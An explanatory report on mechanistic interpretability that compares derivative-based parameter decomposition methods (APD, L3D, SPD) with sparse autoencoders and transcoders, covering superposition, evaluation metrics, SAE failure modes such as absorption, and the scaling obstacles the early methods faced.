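# Can derivative-based parameter decomposition scale to language models and rival sparse autoencoders?

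## What is parameter decomposition, and how does it differ from a sparse autoencoder?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for explaining how a neural network works by splitting its weights, the numbers it learns in training, into many simple parts. Only a few of these parts should matter on any one input. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute and how. Working at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first method under this name in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025).

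The established alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for every input. An SAE looks for patterns in these numbers, while parameter decomposition tries to take apart the weights used to compute them, and those weights stay fixed once training ends.

### Weights and activations in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer with four layers and 768 numbers per token in the residual stream.

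Each layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between tokens using four weight matrices. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K give each token a query vector and a key vector. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information moves from the earlier token to the later one. The value matrix V determines what information moves, and the output matrix O puts the result back into the residual stream.

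The other half is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Its input matrix turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, a nonlinear function pushes most negative values close to zero, and its output matrix turns the 3,072 numbers back into 768. That makes six matrices per layer and 24 in the whole model, with about 28 million weights in total. Nearly all of the model's other 39 million parameters are in the table that converts tokens to vectors.

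### Superposition

Each of those 768 numbers often responds to several unrelated things, and usually does not stand for a single recognisable one, such as French text or an open bracket. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation and demonstrated it in tiny networks. The paper treats a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions if it lets them overlap somewhat, which is called superposition.

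In their smallest demonstration, a network must compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features are always present, the trained network represents only the two most important. When each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, it represents all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Overlapping features can interfere with each other, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is present, with strength 2, measuring along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct values of 2, 0 and 0. But if all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from an input with none of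 the features. Superposition works when features are sparse, that is, absent most of the time.

### What an SAE does with one activation vector

An SAE applies the same arithmetic to a network whose features nobody knows in advance. It is a small network in its own right, with one wide hidden layer, and researchers train it on activations that they record at one place in the model. Call one such activation vector h. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix E, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU:

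z = ReLU(E h + b)

The result z is the sparse code. It has many more entries than h, and nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

ĥ = D z + c

Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction to add. In the example with three features in a plane, h might be (2, 0). If the rows of E are the three feature directions, z is (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns twice the first direction, which is (2, 0) again.

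In practice both matrices start out random and training has to find them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual loss, the quantity that training lowers. It has one term for the error of the reconstruction and one that penalises nonzero entries in the code, with a factor λ to set the balance. In the original recipe:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

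Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. In both cases, the loss does not depend on what the model later does with h. Shi and colleagues therefore call the entries of z "latents" rather than features, because a study would have to establish whether they match the model's own features.

A transcoder has an encoder and decoder like an SAE's, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. It can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) does this for one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

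Transcoders come closer to explaining computation than sparse autoencoders do, but Bushnaq and colleagues object that their functions differ in form from the original network's, which makes it hard to trace an explanation back to the weights. A transcoder can also imitate an MLP's output well while computing it differently. Parameter decomposition works on the weights to avoid both problems.

### Splitting a weight matrix

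Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, remarked in episode *41* (2025) that parameter decomposition sounded almost like a sparse autoencoder for the network itself, after Lee Sharkey, one of its inventors, explained it to him. The comparison is roughly right, because both methods write something complicated as a sum of simple parts and require that few parts be in use at a time. In parameter decomposition, however, the parts add up to a weight matrix.

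The parts are rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each is the product of two vectors, a write vector U and a read vector V (unrelated to the value matrix). When a subcomponent multiplies an activation x, the output is U scaled by the dot product of V and x. The LessWrong post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* points out that this is restrictive, because the output can only lie along U, whatever the input.

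A 2-by-2 matrix is enough to show the idea. Let W have the rows (3, −1) and (3, 1). It is the sum of two subcomponents:

- A reads (1, 1) and writes (1, 2). As a matrix, its rows are (1, 1) and (2, 2).
- B reads (1, −1) and writes (2, 1). As a matrix, its rows are (2, −2) and (1, −1).

For the input x = (1, 1), the full matrix gives W x = (2, 4). The dot product of x with A's read vector is 2, so A contributes 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4), which is the whole output. The dot product with B's read vector is 0, so B contributes nothing, and deleting or halving it would not change the output. For the input (1, −1), only B contributes, and for (1, 0), both do.

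One could also split W by columns, into a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (3, 0) and another with rows (0, −1) and (0, 1). These matrices are also rank-one and sum to W, but on the input (1, 1) they contribute (3, 3) and (−1, 1), and both are needed to produce the output. If the network's real inputs are mostly of the kinds (1, 1) and (1, −1), the split into A and B is the better description. We therefore can't choose between the decompositions from W alone; we also need to know which inputs the network runs on.

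A matrix can also have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and superposition makes this necessary. In the pentagon network, a 2-by-5 matrix compresses five features into two dimensions. Two rank-one subcomponents would be enough to rebuild the matrix, but most inputs would need both. With five subcomponents, one for each feature, an input with a single feature needs only one.

A subcomponent can be dispensable for either of two reasons. The input may contain nothing along its read vector, as with B above, or the subcomponent may write something that makes no difference later, such as a query that matches no token's key. Inspecting one matrix reveals the first case, but detecting the second requires running the rest of the network.

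Some operations need more than one rank-one part. The LessWrong post imagines a network that stores the time of day as an angle in a plane, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. To add three hours, the network must rotate the plane by 45 degrees, which takes two subcomponents that are always active together. Researchers group such subcomponents into a component, which they take to implement one mechanism. According to the post, a transcoder would need a separate feature for each time of day.

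### The four properties

Many decompositions are possible, so the methods need criteria for a good one. Bushnaq and colleagues list four properties. Braun and colleagues had earlier named three of them and put the fourth, about removing parts in any combination, in an appendix.

The parts should sum to the network's weights. Two different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so this requirement ties the explanation to the particular network being studied. Any difference left after training becomes an extra part, which should never be needed.

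Few parts should be necessary on any one input, because the best description is the shortest one. Braun and colleagues measure this length in bits. Suppose there are C parts and it takes α bits to record how much a part matters. A full list for one input takes C × α bits. If only L parts matter, a list of just those parts takes α bits for each, plus log₂(C) bits to identify it. With 10,000 parts, 8 bits of precision and 200 active parts, the full list takes 80,000 bits and the short one about 4,300.

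It should be possible to remove the unneeded parts in any combination, wholly or partly, which is a much stricter requirement than being able to remove them all at once. If one part adds 3 to some output and another subtracts 3, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one does damage, so neither is unneeded. Braun and colleagues also describe how a decomposition could cheat without this rule. It could consist of expert networks unrelated to the network under study, one for each task, plus a last part equal to the network's weights minus the sum of the experts. The parts would then sum to the right weights, and a single expert would suffice on every input, but the decomposition would reveal nothing about the original network. Switching the last part halfway on would expose the trick. Bushnaq and colleagues call this requirement mechanistic faithfulness, because it is meant to ensure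 that the parts reproduce how the network computes its output as well as the output itself.

Finally, each part should be simple. Otherwise the entire network could count as a single part, which sums to the weights and is the only part any input needs. Restricting the parts to rank one rules this out.

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's mechanisms add up linearly in its weights. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that whether it holds outside toy models is an empirical question.

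How sharply parameter decomposition differs from transcoders depends on how many of the four properties one requires. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes a part by what it reads, when it is active and what it writes, and under that description a transcoder is also a parameter decomposition. The paper's method trains the active parts to rebuild a matrix's output on real data. It omits the separate training terms that earlier work used to tie the parts to the weights and to make them withstand ablation (removal).

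### Three measures

Comparisons between the methods rest mainly on three numbers. The first, L0, is the average number of parts active at a token. A decomposition that uses 4 parts on one token, 2 on the next and 6 on a third has an L0 of 4. In an SAE or transcoder, a part is active when its entry in the code is not zero. In most parameter decompositions, a part is active when its causal importance is above zero or some small threshold. Causal importance is a prediction, from 0 to 1, of how necessary the part is at that token. The same L0 can represent different amounts of machinery because a CLT feature writes to several layers, while a subcomponent belongs to one matrix.

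The other two measures are based on how the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original. Suppose the text reads "The sky is" and the next word is "blue". If the original model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5, its cross-entropy loss on this word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If the reconstructed model gives it 0.25, the loss rises to 1.39. The increase of 0.69 is the cross-entropy (CE) degradation, which researchers average over a large body of text.

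CE degradation depends only on the probability given to the word that actually came next, while KL divergence takes every word's probability into account. Suppose the original model gave 0.5 to "blue", 0.3 to "clear" and 0.2 to "falling", and the reconstruction gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next word was "blue", the loss is unchanged, so CE degradation is zero. KL divergence multiplies each original probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the new one and adds up the results: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.19. It is zero only if the two lists of probabilities are identical, so it is the better test of whether a reconstruction behaves like the original rather than just performing about as well.

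### In what sense "derivative-based"

The label "derivative-based" covers two different uses of gradients. A gradient lists, for every weight, how fast some quantity changes when that weight changes slightly.

The early methods use gradients to decide which parts matter. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from Braun and colleagues, takes the gradient of each network output with respect to the weights, multiplies it elementwise by the part's weights, and sums the products. The sum estimates how much that output would change if the part were removed. The part's score is the root mean square of these estimates across the outputs. For the 2-by-2 example with input (1, 1), A's estimates are 2 and 4, so its score is √((4 + 16)/2), or about 3.2, and B's score is 0. These estimates are exact because the example is linear. In a real network they are only first-order approximations and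 can fail badly, for example when an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token and small changes have no visible effect.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, which takes the idea most literally by decomposing the gradient itself. For each input, L3D measures the distance between the network's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input, then computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights. It then looks for a set of directions in weight space from which any one of these gradients can be rebuilt using only a few directions. The procedure resembles an SAE with gradients in place of activations.

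*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) takes a related approach, building rank-one parts from statistics of the activations entering a weight matrix and the gradients at its output. The aim is to separate weights used for verbatim recall from those used for more general behaviour. These statistics approximate the curvature of the loss averaged over a dataset, so they do not show which parts are needed for a particular input.

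Later methods stopped scoring parts by gradients. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, argue that gradient scores are often poor approximations of a part's true causal importance. Their method, SPD, trains small networks to predict that importance and checks the predictions by weakening parts at random. Training still relies on gradients. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in the 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, also uses them to adjust the ablation masks, the multipliers from 0 to 1 that switch supposedly unneeded parts off or partly off. It follows the gradient towards the masks that most harm the output. Only the early methods are therefore derivative-based in the strict sense of scoring parts by gradients. If the term covers any method trained by gradient descent, it includes all of them and SAEs too.

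## What standard do sparse autoencoders set?

SAEs have scaled to much larger language models than parameter decomposition has. OpenAI researchers trained an SAE on GPT-4 in 2024, two years before Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters in 2026. SAEs' faults are also well documented because so many people have tested them. A rival method could become more competitive by scaling to models as large, or by avoiding those faults.

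### Scale and cost

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues describe an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents. The same year, Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of them activated at least occasionally. Shi and colleagues caution that these figures give the size of a dictionary, not the number of features in the model, since many latents probably overlap.

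Both models are proprietary. For open models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most extensive collections of SAEs, covering Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has a transcoder and SAEs at three places (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream). Most of these have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, but at four depths in each model the residual-stream SAEs have up to a million. The target L0 ranges from 10 to 150.

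Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are available only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, so the 27-billion-parameter figure applies only to per-layer transcoders. CLTs are harder to scale because their features also write to later layers. A 10-layer model needs 55 blocks of decoder weights, and a 20-layer model needs 210. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to keep the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but they still had to spread the weights over many devices.

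Training a single SAE takes fairly little compute. Training one on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 typically uses 500 million tokens, and training one on a small chess-playing transformer takes less than a day on a single A100 graphics processor. A full collection takes much more compute because it needs a separate SAE for every place in the model, width and sparsity level. The first Gemma Scope, with more than 400 SAEs, used over 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to Shi and colleagues. For the second, Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, but the technical paper gives no compute figure.

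### How much performance survives

Inserting an SAE into a model raises the model's cross-entropy (CE) loss somewhat, but an increase of, say, 0.2 is hard to judge as large or small by itself.

Gao and colleagues expressed the increase in loss from inserting an SAE in terms of training compute. A language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, so one can calculate how much compute would have produced a model with the same loss as the one containing the SAE. For example, if loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05 and the intact model has a loss of 2.00, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 2.00 × 10^0.05, or about 2.24. An SAE that raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.24 therefore recovers 10 per cent of the pretraining compute, while one that raises it only to 2.02 recovers about 82 per cent.

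When the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 per cent as much compute. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost nine tenths of its abilities. The damage was still substantial for a change at one layer, and the measure doesn't show which abilities suffered.

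How much an SAE raises the loss also depends on where it is inserted. McDougall and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, although all three missed a similar share of the activation variance. One likely reason is that an error in one MLP's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. Parameter decomposition can replace every weight matrix at once. This is a harder test than replacing activations at one place, so the same CE degradation would be a better result than it is for an SAE.

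Replacing many layers with activation-based tools leaves much unexplained. In an 18-layer model, Anthropic researchers traced paths of influence from input to output through a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents. They added its reconstruction errors back as "error nodes" so that the replacement would match the original model exactly on a given prompt. Shi and colleagues report that 61 per cent of the influence, weighted by strength, ran through latents alone, while the rest passed through at least one error node. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, only 37 per cent ran through latents alone.

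Some of the damage comes from training SAEs to reconstruct activations, because activations can vary a lot along a direction without affecting the output. Dan Braun and colleagues (2024) instead trained SAEs to preserve the model's output probabilities and later activations. At the same L0, these SAEs increased the loss by less than 45 per cent as much as ordinary SAEs did. In one case, the ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a high-variance direction that barely affected the output after the first token, while the new one used two.

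### Splitting, absorption and unstable latents

Feature splitting happens when one broad feature breaks into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. For example, an SAE might have one latent for apostrophes, while a larger SAE has several, each for apostrophes in a different context. The split may reflect distinctions the model itself makes, or it may be an artefact of how SAEs are scored in training.

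Makelov and colleagues (2025) showed that the second explanation is possible. On artificial data with only two true features, a mixture of two clusters in 100 dimensions, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2 small, they found a simple two-valued property spread over at least ten latents, each of which activated on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. A larger dictionary can therefore score better without telling us more about the model. Bushnaq and colleagues present reduced splitting as one of the main advantages of parameter decomposition.

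In absorption, a latent for a general feature stays silent on some of the inputs where it should be active, because a more specific latent has taken over its job. A small calculation shows why training can reward this. Suppose that 10 per cent of tokens are the word "short" and 30 per cent are other words beginning with S. An SAE has one latent for "begins with S" and one for "short", and each has strength 1 when active. "Short" activates both, so the average sparsity penalty is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Now let the "short" latent write the S direction as well. It can rebuild the activation alone, the S latent stays off, and the penalty falls to 0.4. The reconstruction is perfect both times. (If we require every decoder direction to have length 1, the penalty is 0.44, which is still lower.)

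Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", while a latent specific to that word did. Removing the word-specific latent lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the wrong ones, by more than 6, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 400. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. An explanation based on the first latent's name would be wrong for this word, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

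Absorption is at least partly fixable. A Matryoshka SAE trains its first latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, so a general latent cannot rely on later, more specific ones. According to Shi and colleagues, this reduced measured absorption on the first-letter task from 0.49 to 0.05 but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Gemma Scope 2 uses this kind of training, so a rival method should be compared with Matryoshka SAEs and not just with SAEs trained the original way.

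Retraining an SAE with a different random seed can also change its latents. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs of 3,072 latents and found that 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but such matches are far closer than chance would produce. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others respond mainly to rare surface patterns in the text. Seed variation is therefore a stronger reason to distrust individual latents than to distrust the SAE as a whole.

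### Unexplained error and attention

Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share of the variance, for a dictionary with d latents, with this formula:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

This gives about 31 per cent with 16,000 latents and about 22 per cent with a million. If the fitted curve continued to hold, no dictionary of any size would get below 18.6 per cent. Shi and colleagues stress that this floor is an extrapolation and that nobody has proved the error irreducible. Part of the error may come from structure that is not sparse, or that forms a circle, like the imagined 24-hour clock from earlier. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle.

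These errors matter to the model's behaviour. When Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE latents and removed the error nodes in the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed.

SAEs also leave part of attention unexplained. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs for the combined output of the attention heads, which can describe what information attention has moved to a token. They do not explain why the information came from one earlier token rather than another, which depends on the query and key matrices. Circuit tracing with transcoders has the same limitation because it holds attention patterns fixed. Parameter decomposition can be applied directly to the query and key matrices, so it could improve on SAEs here even without matching them elsewhere.

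### Benchmarks and practical tasks

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), is the closest thing to a common standard. It compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including how well a few latents detect a named concept and how well a language model can predict when a latent will activate from a written description of it. The same change can improve some measures and worsen others. Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and the description score for every design, but worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka.

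High scores can also overstate what an SAE has learned. Shi and colleagues describe controls in which researchers froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values, or kept its directions close to them, and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on the description test and 0.69 on detecting concepts with a single latent, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. On a harder causal test in GPT-2 small, a random decoder did much worse than a trained one. In a 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin recommended dropping two of its measures. On one of them, a perfect dictionary of known features ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. A similar description score alone would be weak evidence that a parameter decomposition had found the model's real parts.

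Practical tasks avoid some of these problems because they have right answers that don't depend on any theory of features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation.

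The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat text closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

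The SAEs did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on this sort of task with simple methods and no SAE. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. This warning applies to any rival method too, since comparisons between the methods usually start with reconstruction.

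The stronger case for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already named. Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet had latents that seemed to respond to deception and to security flaws in code, and forcing selected latents to be active changed the model's output in the expected way. The researchers chose those examples because they worked, so we can't judge from them how reliable the approach is.

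Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both changed their interpretability priorities. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to fundamental SAE research, which they judged over-invested in, but kept SAEs as a tool. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the same team's wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 that month, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledged the change of priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic in December. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, and now puts more weight on safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Anthropic's research fellows were still developing a new kind of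 SAE, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June. Parameter decomposition also aims to decompose models fully, so these shifts hardly suggest that the labs are waiting for a better way to do it.

Individual neurons, which need no extra training, may also compete with SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. In preliminary checks of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but objects that the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. SAEBench did find that SAEs scored above individual neurons on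 concept detection and descriptions in smaller models, but a new decomposition should still have to beat the neurons.

### Does a win over transcoders count against SAEs?

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their decomposition mainly with transcoders. How much this tells us about SAEs depends partly on how transcoders compare with SAEs, and published results conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and that their lead grew with model size. But the first Gemma Scope release reported that transcoders for Gemma 2 2B had a worse trade-off between sparsity and fidelity than SAEs on MLP outputs at all six layers tested. Uneven tuning may explain the disagreement, as Shi and colleagues note and both teams acknowledged.

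In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model whose features are known and trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active at each token, so its output is a sum of 8 known vectors. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, both with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8, and looked for the closest match to each true vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also nearly four times lower, although it had the harder task of predicting the MLP's output from its input.

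This is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions. It is weaker evidence that transcoders are better than SAEs in general, because the MLP in this model has almost the same form as a transcoder, with a wide hidden layer in which few units are active. Korznikov and colleagues answer that the transcoder also performed better with other sparsity levels and selection rules, when the match was no longer exact. But those variants still resemble the model's MLP much more closely than an SAE does, so a transcoder may have less of an advantage on an ordinary dense MLP.

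Beating transcoders is therefore only partial evidence that parameter decomposition can rival SAEs. A parameter decomposition that reproduces an MLP's output with less damage to the loss than a transcoder might still do more damage than an SAE on that output, as the transcoders did in Gemma 2 2B. Residual-stream SAEs are harder to compare with parameter decomposition, because they describe what a model represents at a given point in the network and don't replace any particular weights. Comparing the two would require a task that both can attempt, such as finding an unexpected cause of a model's behaviour or predicting the effect of an intervention.

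A direct comparison on the Sparse Transformer would favour parameter decomposition. Each neuron's vector is a column of the MLP's output matrix, and splitting that matrix column by column gives the correct answer with 8 parts active at every token. A method that works on the weights has direct access to those columns, while SAEs and transcoders have to infer them from activations.

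## How did the early methods use derivatives, and why did they stay small?

Researchers published three parameter decomposition methods in the first half of 2025: APD in January, L3D in April and SPD in June. APD and L3D used derivatives to find the parts of a network that matter on a given input. SPD dropped derivatives for this step and succeeded on toy models where APD had failed. Its first trial on a real language model, in November, covered just two sentences.

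### How APD chooses parts

Braun and colleagues treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ. They write θ as a sum of parts P₁, P₂ and so on. Each part is a vector as long as θ, so it can include weights from any layer. The parts start random, and each training step must determine which of them the network needs on the current input.

Testing every combination of removals would take far too many runs, so APD uses the gradient-based score described earlier, known as an attribution. For part c on input x it is

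A_c(x) = √( (1/d) × Σ (∇f_o(x) · P_c)² )

Here f_o is one of the network's d outputs, ∇f_o is its gradient with respect to the weights, and the sum runs over all the outputs. Computing each gradient takes a separate backward pass. That is practical for a toy network with 5 or 100 outputs, but a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands.

APD then adds up the parts with the highest attributions and runs the input through the network again with only those parts. It selects the parts across a batch of inputs. With 2,048 inputs and an average of 1.28 parts per input, it keeps the 2,621 highest attributions in the batch, so one input can use three parts and another none.

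Training adjusts the parts to lower the sum of three losses:

loss = faithfulness + β × minimality + α × simplicity

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the parts. The minimality loss is the difference between the original output and the output of the second run. In some experiments it also compares activations inside the network, because the selected parts might otherwise compute the right output in a different way.

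The simplicity loss pushes each active part towards low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of rank-one pieces needed to build it. Gradient descent cannot lower rank directly because rank changes in whole steps, so APD instead penalises the strengths of those pieces (the singular values), each raised to a power p of at most 1. If p is 0.9, one piece of strength 1 has a penalty of 1, while two pieces of strength 0.5 have a combined penalty of about 1.07, so training tends to merge the two into one.

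APD penalizes a decomposition for the number of parts active on each input, but not for the total number of parts. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) asked Sharkey why the total doesn't count too. APD might use parts 1, 3 and 5 on one input and parts 2, 4 and 6 on another, even if the network does the same thing both times. Sharkey replied that training should merge such duplicates, since both sets have to match the same mechanism in the network. Filan noted that this assumes the network has a true decomposition for the method to approach. Sharkey was undecided about that, and said we may simply prefer the shortest explanation.

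### What APD recovered

Toy models avoid the difficulty because their builders know roughly what the answer should be. In the pentagon network described earlier, the natural parts are the five columns of the weight matrix, one for each feature. Standard matrix factorisations cannot find these five columns because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

APD found them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between each true column and its closest match, and 0.996 in a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions. But the parts were too short, at 89 and 94 per cent of the correct length respectively. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity loss shrank them even though the minimality loss worked in the opposite direction.

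A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and only 50 neurons. The network had to output x + ReLU(x) for every input x, so it appeared to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. APD found a part for each of the 100 functions. Removing a random half of the parts barely changed the output if the parts in use were kept, but caused a large error if they were removed too.

Some parts also contained a piece of a second function, and the number of parts allowed per input seems to have been the main reason. Allowing one part per input matched the average of one active input out of 100 at a time, but some batches had more active inputs than allowed parts, and APD then put two functions into one part. Allowing 1.28 parts per input left some to spare, and APD spread single functions across several parts. In a two-layer version of the network, restricting each part to rank one per matrix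 almost removed the problem.

The known answers were also less certain than they looked. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 50-neuron network in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* and found that its good performance came from an unintended mixing of its inputs. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing, so the network probably wasn't computing 100 functions with 50 neurons in the intended sense. APD's parts could still match the network's weights, but that match is weak evidence that APD can separate computations in superposition.

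### Why APD could not grow

APD often needed extensive tuning even on these models. The worst case was a small network that the team had wired by hand to compute four trigonometric functions. Minor changes to APD's settings produced very different decompositions, and the published example was the best of many runs. Apollo Research's *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, the post that announced the method, called the prototype too sensitive for language models.

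Memory was the other obstacle. If APD split the earlier four-layer language model, which has 28 million weights, into 10,000 full-size parts, it would have to store 10,000 × 28 million = 280 billion numbers. At four bytes each, that is 1.1 terabytes. APD's optimiser keeps two more numbers for each one it trains, which brings the total to about 3.4 terabytes for a model that fits into a few hundred megabytes. If the number of parts grows in proportion to the number of weights, memory grows with the square of the model's size.

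Braun and colleagues expected to reduce these computing requirements. Theories of superposition suggest that a network can hold many separate mechanisms only if most of them have low rank or occupy few layers, so full-size parts should be unnecessary. They also argued, without measurements to support it, that SAEs might require at least as much computing, because reverse-engineering a network with them would take an SAE at every layer and a way to connect their latents.

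### L3D: decomposing the gradients

APD uses gradients to score its parts. L3D, from Chrisman and colleagues, instead decomposes the gradients described earlier, which show how changes to the weights would move the network's output on one input towards or away from its output on another. Each gradient g has one number per weight, and L3D tries to rebuild it from a few directions:

g ≈ V_out × top-k(V_in × g)

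The matrix V_in turns the gradient into one score for each direction. The top-k step keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. V_out then adds up the chosen directions, each multiplied by its score, to rebuild the gradient. If a network had three weights and one input gave the gradient (2, 2, 0), a single direction that changes the first two weights equally would be enough to rebuild it. Training adjusts the directions so that a few can rebuild the gradient for each of many inputs.

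L3D uses a random input for the comparison because a uniform output would favour directions that lead to extreme values, and the average output could hide correlations between outputs. Chrisman and colleagues based this choice on these arguments and did not rigorously test the alternatives. They also store each direction in low-rank form, since full-size directions would bring back APD's memory problem.

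L3D does not require its directions to add up to the network's weights. It can show which changes to the weights would affect the network's output on an input, but it does not divide the existing weights into pieces, and a direction and its opposite are equally good answers. It therefore lacks the first of the four properties described earlier, which ties an explanation to a particular network.

In the pentagon network, L3D's five directions were almost parallel to the true ones. The rebuilt gradients had an error of 19 per cent, measured as the length of their difference from the real gradients divided by the length of the real gradients. In a second network, which mixed 10 inputs into 10 outputs through 5 hidden units, the error was 6.4 per cent, and the directions predicted the mixing coefficients well (r² = 0.92). In a third network, where groups of five inputs always switched on together,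 L3D found a direction for each group and left its spare directions unused.

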